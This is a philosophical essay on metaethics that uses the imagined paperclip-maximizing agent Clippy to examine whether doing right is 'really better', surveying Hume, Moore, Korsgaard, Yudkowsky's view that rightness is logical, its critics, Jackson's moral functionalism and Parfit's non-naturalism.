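# Is doing right really better than maximizing paperclips? Moral realism and orderings that are not part of physics

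## The objection and the ideas it rests on

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. The question of which acts are right belongs to ordinary ethics. Moral realism, one of the main positions in metaethics, is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist who thinks torturing a prisoner for fun is wrong also thinks it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

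Many people find it plausible that doing right is really better than pursuing other aims, and also believe that the world consists, at bottom, of what physics describes. These beliefs seem to conflict, because the equations of physics have terms for mass and charge but none for right and wrong. Some people therefore raise the "really better" objection, that doing right is not really better than pursuing any other aim, however odd, and that human beings only prefer it.

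### Clippy and the child

The objection is easier to see with an imaginary agent, Clippy, who is intelligent and well informed and whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. (A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake.) Suppose Clippy runs a wire factory and a child falls into the machinery. Stopping the line would save the child but ruin a million paperclips. Clippy keeps the line running, and a bystander protests.

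Clippy and the bystander agree on every physical fact. Both know how fast the rollers turn, what they will do to the child's body, how much it will hurt, and how many paperclips will come out at the end. Clippy also knows that the bystander is horrified, and can explain how evolution and upbringing made her so. No experiment would show that either has the facts wrong. They differ in their orderings. An ordering is a ranking of actions or outcomes from better to worse by some standard, and the same outcomes can be ordered in many ways. The bystander ranks the child's life above the paperclips, and Clippy ranks it below them.

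In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky (2012) has an imagined reader ask whether it is "really better to do what's right, than to maximize paperclips". Someone who asks this could be making two separate complaints.

The physics form of the objection is that physics contains no ranking of better and worse, so there is nothing for the bystander to be right about. The authority form is that even if such a ranking exists, perhaps even a true moral one, we still need to explain why anyone should follow it rather than another. An answer to one form can leave the other unanswered. For example, a proof that there are moral facts would answer the physics form, but Clippy could accept the proof and still ask why it should act on moral facts rather than facts about paperclips.

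### No ranking in physics

Physics has plenty of orderings, such as objects by mass or states of a gas by entropy, but nothing in physics marks any of these as a ranking of better over worse. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a passage from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather* in which Death dares another character to grind the universe to powder, sieve it, and produce a single atom of justice.

The thought is much older than the novel. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, credits Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, in the seventeenth century, with first seeing clearly what the scientific picture of the world means for ethics. Pufendorf held that human actions, like other physical motions, are morally indifferent in themselves, and that intelligent beings must add moral values to nature from outside.

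The best-known version of the objection comes from David Hume, in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He says the reader will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. The vice "entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", and the reader finds it only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval.

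In a second example from the same chapter, an oak drops a seed that grows into a sapling, which overtops its parent and kills it. The sapling has destroyed what caused it to exist, as a child does in murdering a parent, but nobody thinks the sapling guilty. Hume concludes that the guilt of parricide cannot consist in these relations of causing and destroying. He expects the reply that the tree has no will, and answers that a will is only the cause of the killing and adds no new relation between killer and victim. A critic may think that the will makes the difference, but that would be a psychological fact, and someone would still have to explain why it makes the killing wrong.

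Hume closes the chapter with a remark that later philosophers turned into a principle, the is-ought gap. He observes that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then without warning begin to say what people ought and ought not to do. An "ought" expresses something new, so the writer must explain how it can follow from premises that contain no "ought".

In the factory, "the rollers will kill the child" does not logically entail that Clippy ought to stop the rollers. The argument needs another premise, such as "one ought not to let a child die for the sake of paperclips", and that premise already contains an "ought". Clippy can build an equally valid argument on the premise that one ought always to choose the option with more paperclips. The gap between "is" and "ought" shows that nobody can derive the bystander's premise from physical description alone, but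 it does not show that her premise is false or on a par with Clippy's. Hume did not conclude from the gap that morality is an illusion. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind, and wrote that nothing could be more real to us than our own feelings of pleasure and uneasiness.

One way to close the gap would be to define the moral word in natural terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", facts about pleasure would be facts about goodness, and no extra premise would be necessary. G. E. Moore attacked every definition of this sort in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. In what is known as the open question argument, he takes a proposed definition and asks whether the thing it equates with goodness is itself good. Someone who asks whether pleasure is good is not asking whether pleasure is pleasant. A person who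 understands "good" and "pleasure" can be unsure of the answer, but nobody who understands "bachelor" can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore inferred that "good" and "pleasant" stand for different things, and that the same test would defeat any other definition.

Philosophers dispute how strong Moore's argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that a philosopher who defines goodness as pleasure will deny that the question is open, so Moore cannot simply assert that it is. He can instead argue that the question at least seems open to competent speakers, and that the simplest explanation is that it is open. But there are other explanations. Before modern chemistry, a competent speaker could sensibly have wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it was, so two words can pick out the same property without competent speakers knowing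 that they do. Another explanation is that to call something good is to approve of it, and a person can admit that a thing is pleasant without yet approving of it. This explanation lets people use Moore's argument while rejecting his conclusion that goodness is a property of its own kind. The argument is most useful as a warning that anyone who answers the "really better" objection by equating "better" with some describable quantity should expect to be asked whether an outcome with more of that quantity is better.

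### Why follow that ranking?

The authority form needs no premise about physics. It arises in ordinary life, without Clippy, whenever doing right requires a great sacrifice. Korsgaard gives the case of a person who must either face death or do something that morality forbids. This person wants to know whether such a terrible claim on her is justified. Korsgaard uses "the normative question" to mean the question of what justifies the claims that morality makes on us.

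Korsgaard distinguishes justifying morality from explaining it. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. If he was right, his story might fully explain how people came to have moral rules, but it would not justify dying for them. Korsgaard observes that people who believed the story would lose their commitment to the rules. An evolutionary account of the bystander's horror raises the same problem, because it explains where the feeling came from but the bystander must still decide whether to go on trusting it.

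She also separates the normative question from doubt about what morality requires. The person facing death may want to check that no exception covers her case, and reviewing the moral reasons would help her do that. But if she already accepts that morality requires the sacrifice and wonders why that should settle what she does, she would learn nothing new from the review.

Her doubt makes sense only because a standard can exist without binding anyone. The rules of chess exist, and it is a fact that a pawn may not move three squares. A child who pushes a pawn three squares while playing at soldiers breaks that rule but makes no mistake. Etiquette exists too, and under its rules the fork goes to the left of the plate, but most people think that a person with no wish to be polite can ignore it. Morality seems different. *Robust vs Formal Normativity II* (Howard and Laskowski 2023) begins by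 contrasting moving a pawn three spaces with driving drunk. There are reasons against both, but only the second is a serious transgression. Philosophers often describe the difference by saying that chess has merely formal normativity, while morality has normative authority, which is what makes a standard binding on an agent.

Part of the case for believing in such a feature comes from conflicts between standards. Suppose morality requires you to stay and help someone, and prudence requires you to take the money and run. You know what each standard requires, but you still have to decide what to do. This can make it seem that a further, authoritative "ought" determines which standard to follow.

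Howard and Laskowski think this extra item is unnecessary. On their view, you weigh all your reasons together, and moral reasons tend to weigh far more than reasons of etiquette, as a dollar is worth more than a cent. They also distinguish reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have. The mafia's code of silence gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it, so outsiders may leave it out of their deliberations, whereas moral reasons are reasons for everybody. If they are right, it may be a mistake to talk of a special kind of authority, but the authority form can be restated as two questions: does "everybody" include an agent that cares only about paperclips, and what gives moral reasons any weight in that agent's deliberations?

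### What is right, what moves an agent, and what binds

Much confusion about Clippy comes from failing to separate three questions: what is right, what would move an agent to do it, and what makes it binding on that agent. Hume distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it. Clippy could know everything about right and wrong without that knowledge affecting what it does.

Something can also supply a motive without having authority. If the bystander offers Clippy two million paperclips to stop the line, Clippy will stop it. The bribe gives Clippy a motive, but nobody would say that the bribe is why saving the child is obligatory. Korsgaard draws a similar lesson from Hobbes, who based the sovereign's authority on irresistible power. If I am obliged to obey only because the sovereign can punish me, then breaking the law is not a crime when I get away with it.

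The harder question is whether a moral requirement can bind an agent that it could never motivate. Hume thought that anyone who claims that moral laws oblige every rational mind must prove that those laws necessarily influence the will of every well-disposed mind. By that test, Clippy's indifference is evidence against the claim, at least if Clippy's mind is well disposed. Other philosophers reject the test and say that a requirement may apply even to an agent that it cannot motivate. Clippy's behaviour cannot settle the question, because both sides expect Clippy to behave the same way.

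### Five answers, and how philosophers divide

Five answers to the objection have serious defenders.

- Rightness is a matter of logic: "better" picks out one particular ordering, and it is a logical fact that this ordering puts the child's life above the paperclips, as Yudkowsky holds.
- The ranking is an irreducible normative fact, which nobody can define or fully describe in non-normative terms (non-naturalism).
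- Reason or agency imposes the ranking, because some norms bind every agent simply in virtue of what it is to be an agent (constitutivism).
- The ranking comes from what agents care about, so that an agent's reasons follow from the values it already holds, in a coherent and informed form (Humean constructivism).
- Nothing answers to the word "really", either because moral claims try to state facts and all the positive ones are false, as in J. L. Mackie's error theory, or because moral judgements express attitudes or plans and do not, at bottom, describe facts (expressivism).

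*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey of academic philosophers conducted in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the questionnaire. Among those who answered the question "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?", 62.1 percent accepted or leaned toward realism, 26.1 percent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 11.8 percent gave some other answer.

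A more detailed question, put to fewer people, received 1,024 answers, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Respondents could endorse more than one view. Naturalist realism, on which moral facts are natural facts, was endorsed by 31.6 percent, non-naturalism by 26.6 percent, constructivism (which included both Kantian and Humean versions) by 20.8 percent, expressivism by 10.6 percent and error theory by 5.3 percent. The list did not include the view that rightness is a matter of logic. On moral motivation, 41.0 percent of respondents favored internalism, roughly the view that a person who sincerely judges an act right must feel some pull toward doing it, and 39.3 percent favored externalism, which denies this.

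These figures measure opinion, and Bourget and Chalmers do not offer them as a guide to the truth because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. They also warn of selection bias, since three quarters of the people they invited did not complete the survey, and most of those who completed it work in the analytic tradition. The question about realism bears mainly on the physics form of the objection, since a philosopher could choose "moral realism" and still believe that Clippy has no reason to stop the line.

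## The answer that rightness is a matter of logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, accepts that physics contains no ranking of better and worse but denies that this counts against morality. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in December 2012, he argues that moral words, like the word "six", refer to something we should not expect to find in physics, and that claims about right and wrong can still be true.

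### The pie and the number six

Yudkowsky begins with three people who come upon a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks each of them should get a third. Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's ideas about fairness equally into account. Nobody has worked for the pie or has any special claim to it, so the usual complications don't arise, and Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. In this simple case, he says, fairness is a mathematical procedure that splits what there is into equal parts, and applying it to the physical situation gives each person a third.

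Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined "fair" to suit Yancy. Yudkowsky replies that a mathematician who states the axiom that no two numbers have the same successor is telling listeners which subject is under discussion, not bullying them into agreement. Xannon's proposal has a different fault, circularity. Nobody could learn what "fzeem" means from being told that it is whatever everyone thinks is fzeem.

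When people argue about fairness in harder cases, one of them may have misapplied a standard they share. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, equal shares would starve them all, and a good standard of fairness would probably call for a lottery. Or someone may have the facts wrong and think there are two pies. But they may mean different standards by "fair", and in that case Yudkowsky thinks they want different things and don't really disagree. He says the same about Clippy and the bystander.

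The comparison with numbers is meant to explain how a standard can be real without having a location. If a table holds two apples in one heap and three in another, the product of the two numbers is six, but you would not find a six by grinding up the table and the apples. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's view in more detail, takes the comparison further. People can miscount the apples and later find their mistake. The number would be the same if nobody looked, and a pill that made you see an extra apple would not put one there. Rightness seems to behave in the same way. If a pill would make you approve of murdering twelve-year-olds, you could not reasonably argue that it is harmless because the murders will be all right once you have taken it.

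Arbital can also use the comparison to answer a sceptic who says that Clippy might be right, since we are often wrong about morality. A person who counts badly and has no theory of numbers can still be sure that the number of apples on the table is not a paperclip. Similarly, someone who is unsure about much of ethics can be fairly sure that making paperclips is not all there is to goodness.

### The stone tablet

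The comparison with numbers doesn't yet show that rightness belongs to logic. To show that it does, Yudkowsky adapts an argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or they are pious because the gods love them. Atheists often ask believers a similar question, whether torture would be good if God commanded it. If it would not, God's commands are not what makes things good.

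Yudkowsky extends the argument to physical objects. Suppose a stone tablet listed everything that is right, and a vandal changed it to recommend killing babies. Killing babies would still be wrong, so the tablet could not have been what made it wrong. The same goes for any other physical thing that someone could alter, including atoms of justice if there were any. Yudkowsky concludes that what is right is "a logical thingy rather than a physical thingy", because the mark of a logical truth is that we cannot coherently picture a world where it is false.

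Physical facts still matter to ethics under this argument. If the rollers in the wire factory were made of soft foam, they would not hurt the child, and Clippy could leave them running. But the vandal cannot change how the verdict depends on the facts. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two actions alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally. Jackson and Pettit (2023) note in *Moral Functionalism* that hardly anyone denies this, and they regard it as a necessary truth that we can know without observation.

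But if nearly everyone accepts it, it cannot favour Yudkowsky's view over the others. Some necessary truths are not truths of logic. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, think that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, though it took chemistry to discover that water is H₂O. A believer in irreducible normative facts can say that moral truths are necessary in a way of their own. An expressivist can say that we still disapprove of killing babies when we imagine the altered tablet, so the killing still strikes us as wrong. Clippy could also run the same thought experiment. No carving on a tablet would make a small heap of paperclips larger than a big one, so whatever the experiment shows about rightness is also true of Clippy's standard.

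Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that only physics, logic or a mixture of the two can make a statement true. He takes this for granted in the 2012 essay, but had stated it earlier in a comment on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a LessWrong post by the user Roko. If the premise is correct, the tablet shows that moral truth is at least partly logical. But a philosopher who thinks there is a third kind of fact has no reason to accept the premise, even after considering the tablet.

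### Two orderings of the same outcomes

The factory case shows what it would mean for a ranking to be a logical fact. In outcome L, the line stops and the child lives. In outcome P, the child dies and Clippy gets its million paperclips. We can simplify each outcome to two numbers, children alive and paperclips, so L is (1, 0) and P is (0, 1,000,000).

Now take two functions. B looks only at the first number, and C looks only at the second:

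- B(L) = 1 and B(P) = 0, so B ranks L first.
- C(L) = 0 and C(P) = 1,000,000, so C ranks P first.

B is a simplified version of the human standard. Yudkowsky gives a better idea of the real one by quoting a list from the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, consciousness, health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and much else. L still ranks above P on any plausible way of combining these.

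Both rankings are logical facts. Given the definitions of B and C and the descriptions of L and P, nothing that happens in the universe could make either ranking false. The bystander and Clippy can check both rankings and will agree on them, but Clippy chooses by C alone. It may work out what ranks highest under B in order to predict the bystander, as a chess player works out an opponent's aims, but this doesn't change its goal. Yudkowsky says that logical facts affect the universe only where some part of the universe is computing them.

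On his account, "better" refers to the full human standard, which B stands in for. The bystander is right when she says that L is better than P. Clippy does not contradict her by choosing P, because it is not claiming that P is better. It finds P "moreclippy", in Yudkowsky's term. He treats "justified" and "arbitrary" the same way. Clippy's goal is arbitrary because nothing justifies it by the standard that "justified" refers to. Clippy could point out that saving the child has no justification by Clippy's standard, but this would be a fact about paperclips and would not make saving the child arbitrary.

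Yudkowsky supports this with a claim about feelings. An unexpectedly short proof gives him a sense of elegance. If someone rewired his brain so that proofs with many vowels set off the same response, he thinks those proofs would feel "vowelly" to him rather than elegant. Similarly, he thinks a person reprogrammed to count paperclips would not feel that making them was right.

Several readers doubted this in the comments on the essay. One pointed out that hypnotists can make people feel disgust at harmless things, and said he had seen no reports that this disgust feels different from ordinary disgust. Another suspected that if someone's brain were changed to value making paperclips, making them would feel exactly like doing right. If these readers are correct, there is less reason to say that Clippy and the bystander have different concepts. Clippy might have a thought that feels like the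 bystander's thought that something is right, and that guides Clippy's choices in the same way. It would then be natural to say that they disagree about what is right.

### What "really" adds

Someone might accept all of this and still ask which outcome is *really* better. Yudkowsky asks what would make an answer true. If "really better" means "ranked higher by B", then L is really better. If it means "ranked higher by C", then P is, but nobody who asks the question wants to know which outcome contains more paperclips. Perhaps "really better" refers to some other standard, D, such as the ranking that every fully informed agent would accept. But D, if there is such a thing, is one more ordering of L and P. Once we know which outcome D ranks higher, we can still ask whether that outcome is really better, and appealing to a further standard, E, would raise the same question.

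Asking which ordering an agent should adopt does not help, because the answer depends on the ordering we use to judge. Adopting B is better if we count children saved, and adopting C is better if we count paperclips. Anyone we ask to decide between them will need an ordering too.

Yudkowsky does not find the regress troubling. He thinks it is "logic all the way down", and that whichever ordering the worried person has in mind probably ranks life above paperclips. He needs the word "probably" because the regress shows only that a question about what is really better has to use some standard, not which standard the person has in mind.

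He also explains why the question still feels open. People cannot read their own source code, so if someone wrote out the function behind your sense of rightness, you would not recognize it. You could see that the formula ranked L first and still wonder whether L was really right, as Moore's open question argument would lead you to expect. This is a reasonable reply to Moore, but if even the correct formula would leave you in doubt, it will be hard to know when you have found it.

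There are three ways out of the regress for someone who thinks that "really" means more than this:

- "Really better" has a truth-condition, but an irreducible one.
- "Really better" has no truth-condition. A person who uses the phrase is endorsing a ranking and is not describing anything.
- Many orderings satisfy every condition that "really better" imposes, so they all qualify equally.

Yudkowsky's premise about physics and logic rules out the irreducible truth-condition. He thinks moral statements are true or false, so he rejects the idea that there is no truth-condition. He also would not accept that many orderings qualify equally, since he thinks the word "better" already picks out one of them.

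### The Pebblesorters

A fable that Yudkowsky published in 2008 illustrates how a word could pick out an ordering that nobody can write down. The Pebblesorters are creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They are sure that a heap of 7 or 13 is correct and that a heap of 8 is not, but they quarrel bitterly about larger heaps. The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters have never worked this out. A heap of 91 could seem correct to them until somebody arranged it in 7 rows of 13.

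The Pebblesorters' disputes about heaps have right answers, and they can make progress toward them even though none of them can state the standard they are using. A human mathematician could settle every one of these disputes and still have no desire to build a heap. In the same way, Clippy could settle the bystander's moral questions and still have no desire to do what is right. Evolution may explain why the Pebblesorters love primes, but it does not make 13 prime. If they had evolved to love even numbers instead, they would not care whether 13 was prime, but it still would be.

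In his essays of that year, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to morality, which he described as a fixed computation. In the discussion of *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Roko distinguished the computation that humanity "just happens to instantiate" from whatever computation humanity instantiates. If a virus made everyone enjoy cruelty, humanity would be running a different computation. On Yudkowsky's view, the word "right", as we use it now, would still refer to the old one, so cruelty would still be wrong even though people had stopped caring about that.

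According to Arbital, the fixed computation starts from what a person values now and takes account of the arguments that could change the person's mind. It also includes the person's own standards for telling a good argument from a trick, since some experiences might change people's minds without giving them any reason to change. Nobody can carry out the whole computation, which is why people can be uncertain about what is right.

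### Biology and the choice of axioms

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied on his blog a few weeks after the essay appeared, in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013). He agrees with Yudkowsky about the pie and the stone tablet, and he regards moral reasoning as a kind of applied logic, but he objects to the claim that morality is entirely logic. Logic needs axioms, and he thinks Yudkowsky "sneaked in" the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He says biology can justify that assumption, though logic and physics cannot. In his view, morality makes sense for beings with certain needs and goals, as Aristotle thought, and human nature supplies the axioms.

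One of the readers who defended Yudkowsky in the comments suggested that the two men disagreed less than they seemed to, because Yudkowsky would agree that biology explains why people care about morality and not about paperclips. Pigliucci answered that he could not see how Yudkowsky could say this and still hold that morality is entirely a matter of logic. He added that numbers may have an essence that axioms can capture, but morality is a contingent concept that applies to contingent beings.

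Yudkowsky can say this by using Korsgaard's distinction between explaining morality and justifying it. Biology explains why human brains compute something like B, but it does not make B's results correct. Pigliucci's own view has trouble here, because if human nature justifies the axioms, a species whose nature led it to eat its young would seem equally justified in doing so.

But Pigliucci is right that logic alone does not select B. The same logic yields C's ranking from C's definition. Yudkowsky himself says that axioms point out a subject and do not prove that anyone should care about it, so the authority form of the objection remains unanswered.

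### Whether moral argument resembles proof

Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, raised a different objection in *Morality Isn't Logical* (December 2012). Every system of logic he knows of has a concept of proof and a way to check whether an argument is one. If the system is consistent, someone who has checked a proof can accept its conclusion without worrying that another proof will establish the opposite. Moral argument has nothing like this. People constantly answer one moral argument with another for the opposite conclusion, and what they conclude may depend on their mood or on the order in which they hear the arguments. For all we know, Dai says, a person who reasons about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

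Pigliucci thought this was a weak argument. Logic also covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proof, and people dispute plain facts about evolution and vaccines without making those facts doubtful. One reply on LessWrong compared today's moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned about numbers without clear definitions and quarreled over whether irrational numbers exist. Their confusion did not make arithmetic impossible, and later mathematicians gave it firmer foundations.

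The comparison shows that there can be facts about a subject even when people's reasoning about it is muddled, but not that morality will turn out as well as arithmetic did. Dai replied that he had never claimed careful reasoning about morality was impossible, only that nobody yet knows how to do it and that it may be impossible. He suggested that the question of which mathematical sets really exist might have the same problem.

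Yudkowsky joined the discussion and conceded that he had not given morality an "effective description", meaning one explicit enough to apply without relying on human intuition. He believes that such a description exists, but his own moral arguments usually appeal to reasons he hopes his readers share, and he does not derive them from axioms. He used "logical" to mean that moral reasoning uses something like axioms to narrow down a range of abstract possibilities, whereas physical reasoning is an attempt to locate things in the actual universe.

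Dai wondered how much of the original claim this left. The claim might mean only that an algorithm could describe how people think about morality, but in that sense literary criticism is logical too. Or it might mean that people's reasons amount to a consistent set of axioms that nobody has yet discovered, which goes well beyond what anyone knows. To clarify Yudkowsky's view, a commenter, RobbBB, divided it into three claims: that precise versions of words like "fair" are reasonable candidates for what people mean by them, that these versions involve nothing stranger than physics and mathematics, and that it is useful to keep using moral terms. Dai said that if he granted the first claim, he could not currently think of an objection to the other two.

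I think Dai has found the weakest point in the theory.

If the order of the arguments can change a person's conclusions, then "the result of considering all the arguments" does not describe a single result, and the word "right" has no single function to refer to. Yudkowsky could add a rule about which order counts, but he would have to explain why that rule belongs to the meaning of "right". The ranking of L over P would probably be the same in any order, but the answers to many harder questions might not be.

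### Relativism and human chauvinism

Other critics say that the theory is relativism under another name. Roko argued in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* that Yudkowsky's position is no different in practice from anti-realism. Aliens with a different list of values would have no reason to discover ours, and they would not change theirs if they learned about our list and how we came by it. Roko thought that calling our list "true goodness" only makes it sound authoritative.

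The discussion turned to the Babyeaters, an alien species in one of Yudkowsky's stories who eat their own young and think it right. Yudkowsky said that humans and Babyeaters are talking about different subjects, not disagreeing about morality, so a computer that translates the Babyeaters' word as "morality" mistranslates it. With a better translation, he said, the two species would agree about both what is moral and what is "babyeating".

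A commenter replied that this invites a charge of chauvinism. We prefer one thing and the Babyeaters prefer another, so why should we do what we prefer? The commenter thought the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer", and that people dislike this answer because it seems to let one human culture trample on another. Yudkowsky answered instead that we should do it because children should live and be happy. This reason does not mention humans or their preferences. It is a physical fact that humans find such reasons compelling, but he does not think this is part of what makes saving a child right. A relativist would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them, but Yudkowsky says it would still be wrong.

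That is a good answer to the charge of relativism, at least if relativism means that what is right changes with what people want. It does less to answer the charge of chauvinism. The commenter had already accepted that changing humans would not change what is right. The commenter's question was why Yudkowsky had singled out this computation, and the commenter's own answer was that he had looked at human brains and liked what he found. Yudkowsky can reply that it is right to prefer this computation, but "right" refers to that same computation, so the reply will persuade only someone who already cares about it. He accepts this, since he thinks no argument could move every possible mind.

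The point about translation is also a problem for Yudkowsky's theory when humans disagree with each other. Another commenter imagined someone saying that Spaniards do not disagree with us about morality, because their word *ética* refers to a different subject. This is absurd, because *ética* means ethics even if Spaniards have different priorities. The commenter then imagined a defender of slavery saying the same thing about abolitionists. On Yudkowsky's theory, the two do disagree if they share a standard that one of them has misapplied, so that the defender of slavery would change his mind if he knew more and thought harder. Whether all human moral disagreements are like this is an empirical question. Where they are not, the theory implies that the two sides are not contradicting each other.

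Yudkowsky's descriptions of his position differ mostly in vocabulary, though they seem inconsistent. In the 2012 essay he says that the view that logical facts make moral statements true is not moral anti-realism. In a later exchange with the philosopher David Pearce he wrote, "I'm a moral cognitivist but not a moral realist." (A cognitivist thinks that moral statements are true or false.) In that exchange he used "realism" for the idea that some facts, such as the goodness of happiness, would motivate any mind that knew them. He rejects that idea in the essay too, where Clippy is unmoved by what is right.

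Arbital says that the theory saves realism but gives up "internalism", by which it means that a valid moral argument ought to be able to persuade anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes a remark that a philosopher who declares herself a realist has done little more than clear her throat. If realism requires only that moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, Yudkowsky's view arguably counts as realism, because a change in everyone's wants would not make cruelty right. But human minds do determine which function the word "right" refers to, and some philosophers will think that is too much dependence for realism.

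### Jackson's moral functionalism

Academic philosophy has a similar theory, which Frank Jackson developed in the 1990s, partly with Philip Pettit. Arbital lists it among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's view. It is called moral functionalism, and it holds that moral words get their meanings from their places in a theory that ordinary people already know how to use. Jackson and Pettit call this theory folk morality and divide it into three kinds of clause:

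- Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. An example is that killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other. An example is that the best option is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. An example is that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit define the moral words by a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Suppose folk morality contained only four clauses: torture is wrong, keeping promises is right, nothing is both right and wrong, and people tend to avoid what they believe to be wrong. The method replaces "right" with x and "wrong" with y. The theory then becomes the claim that there are two properties, x and y, such that torture has y, keeping promises has x, nothing has both, and people tend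 to avoid what they believe to have y. "Wrong" can now be defined without moral words, since an act is wrong if it has the property that fills the y place.

The real theory would have many more clauses. If T is the whole of folk morality and x₁ to xₙ replace its moral terms, with xᵢ in the place of "right", the definition is:

*a* is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that *a* has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ).

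This explains why two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, since the non-moral facts settle whether an act has the property. It also gives a more exact account of how a moral word could refer to something speakers cannot fully describe. They know the role, but they may have to do a lot of moral philosophy to find out what fills it.

People disagree about the clauses, and some of their present beliefs are inconsistent or prejudiced. Jackson and Pettit therefore base the definitions on "mature folk morality", which is what folk morality would become after enough criticism and reflection. They hope people would converge on a single theory, but they admit there might be several. In that case speakers would mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their disagreements would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit argue that every account of moral language has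 to allow for this possibility, because what people mean by their words is always an empirical matter.

Under moral functionalism, whether anything is right or wrong depends on whether any properties fill the roles. Someone could insist, for example, that a property counts as rightness only if believing that an act has it entails wanting the act done, and then argue that no such property exists. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the requirement. When physicists split the atom, they gave up the idea that atoms are indivisible instead of concluding that there were no atoms. Jackson and Pettit also find it hard to believe that moral language would be so useful to people who live together and have to settle conflicts between their interests if its terms referred to nothing.

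On this theory, whether a word in Clippy's language means "right" depends on how much each kind of clause matters. Imagine a society of paperclip maximizers with a word, "clight", that they use in reasoning and decisions just as we use "right". Its internal role and output clauses match those of "right", but its input clauses are all about paperclips. If a word must have roughly our input clauses to mean "right", then "clight" means something else, and Yudkowsky is correct that the maximizers do not disagree with us about morality. If the word's role in guiding action matters more, "clight" is a good translation of "right", and we and the maximizers disagree about which acts are right. Jackson and Pettit require the clauses to be similar enough, but they give no rule for weighing one kind against another.

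## The answer that rightness is an irreducible fact

Yudkowsky recognizes two kinds of fact, physical and logical. Non-naturalists believe in a third kind, normative facts that nobody could state in non-normative terms. On their view, the bystander states one of these facts when she says it is really better to stop the line. The regress of standards then ends, because "really better" stands for being better, which nobody can define in other terms, and not for another ordering that someone could write down and question.

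The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, thinks "primitivism" might be a better name than "non-naturalism", since "non-natural" can suggest something ghostly. On his account, if you listed every property that anyone can fully describe without normative words, including the properties of gods and ghosts if there are any, you would still have left out goodness and wrongness. He compares non-naturalists with people who think that consciousness is not physical. Those people need to believe only that consciousness does not reduce to anything else, not that it consists of some other kind of stuff.

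### From Moore to Parfit

Moore accused anyone who tried to define goodness of committing the "naturalistic fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a very poor name. Moore's targets included theories that have little to do with nature, such as the theory that to be good is to be commanded by a God outside the natural world. Nor is it a fallacy to conclude that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant. The argument just leaves out a premise, that whatever is pleasant is good.

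A non-naturalist can accept even that premise, since two properties can always occur together and still be distinct. They can likewise say that the child's death guarantees that Clippy acts wrongly, so that Clippy acts wrongly in every possible world with the same death in the same circumstances, and still hold that the wrongness is something further. This is how non-naturalists accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral.

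Moore's view was out of fashion for much of the twentieth century. Many philosophers accepted his arguments against defining goodness but could not believe in the indefinable property he proposed instead, so they gave up on moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau, Derek Parfit and David Enoch are among those who have revived non-naturalism since 2000.

Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that normative facts differ in kind from natural ones, so that no discovery could show them to be the same, just as no discovery could show that a river is a sonnet. He rejected the comparison with water and H₂O that critics use against Moore. The ordinary idea of water is the idea of whatever stuff fills the lakes and falls as rain, which leaves chemistry to discover what that stuff is. He thought the idea of what someone ought to do leaves nothing similar to discover, so it could not turn out to be an idea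 of some natural property.

To see the difference he had in mind, take two facts about the factory:

- The rollers will kill the child.
- The fact that the rollers will kill the child is a decisive reason to stop them.

Clippy and the bystander both know that the rollers will kill the child, and an engineer could confirm it. The other fact is about how much this matters. Defining a "reason" as whatever would move a well-informed person would turn this second fact into a psychological prediction about what such a person would do, and Parfit thought that no such prediction could amount to the claim that something counts in favour of an act.

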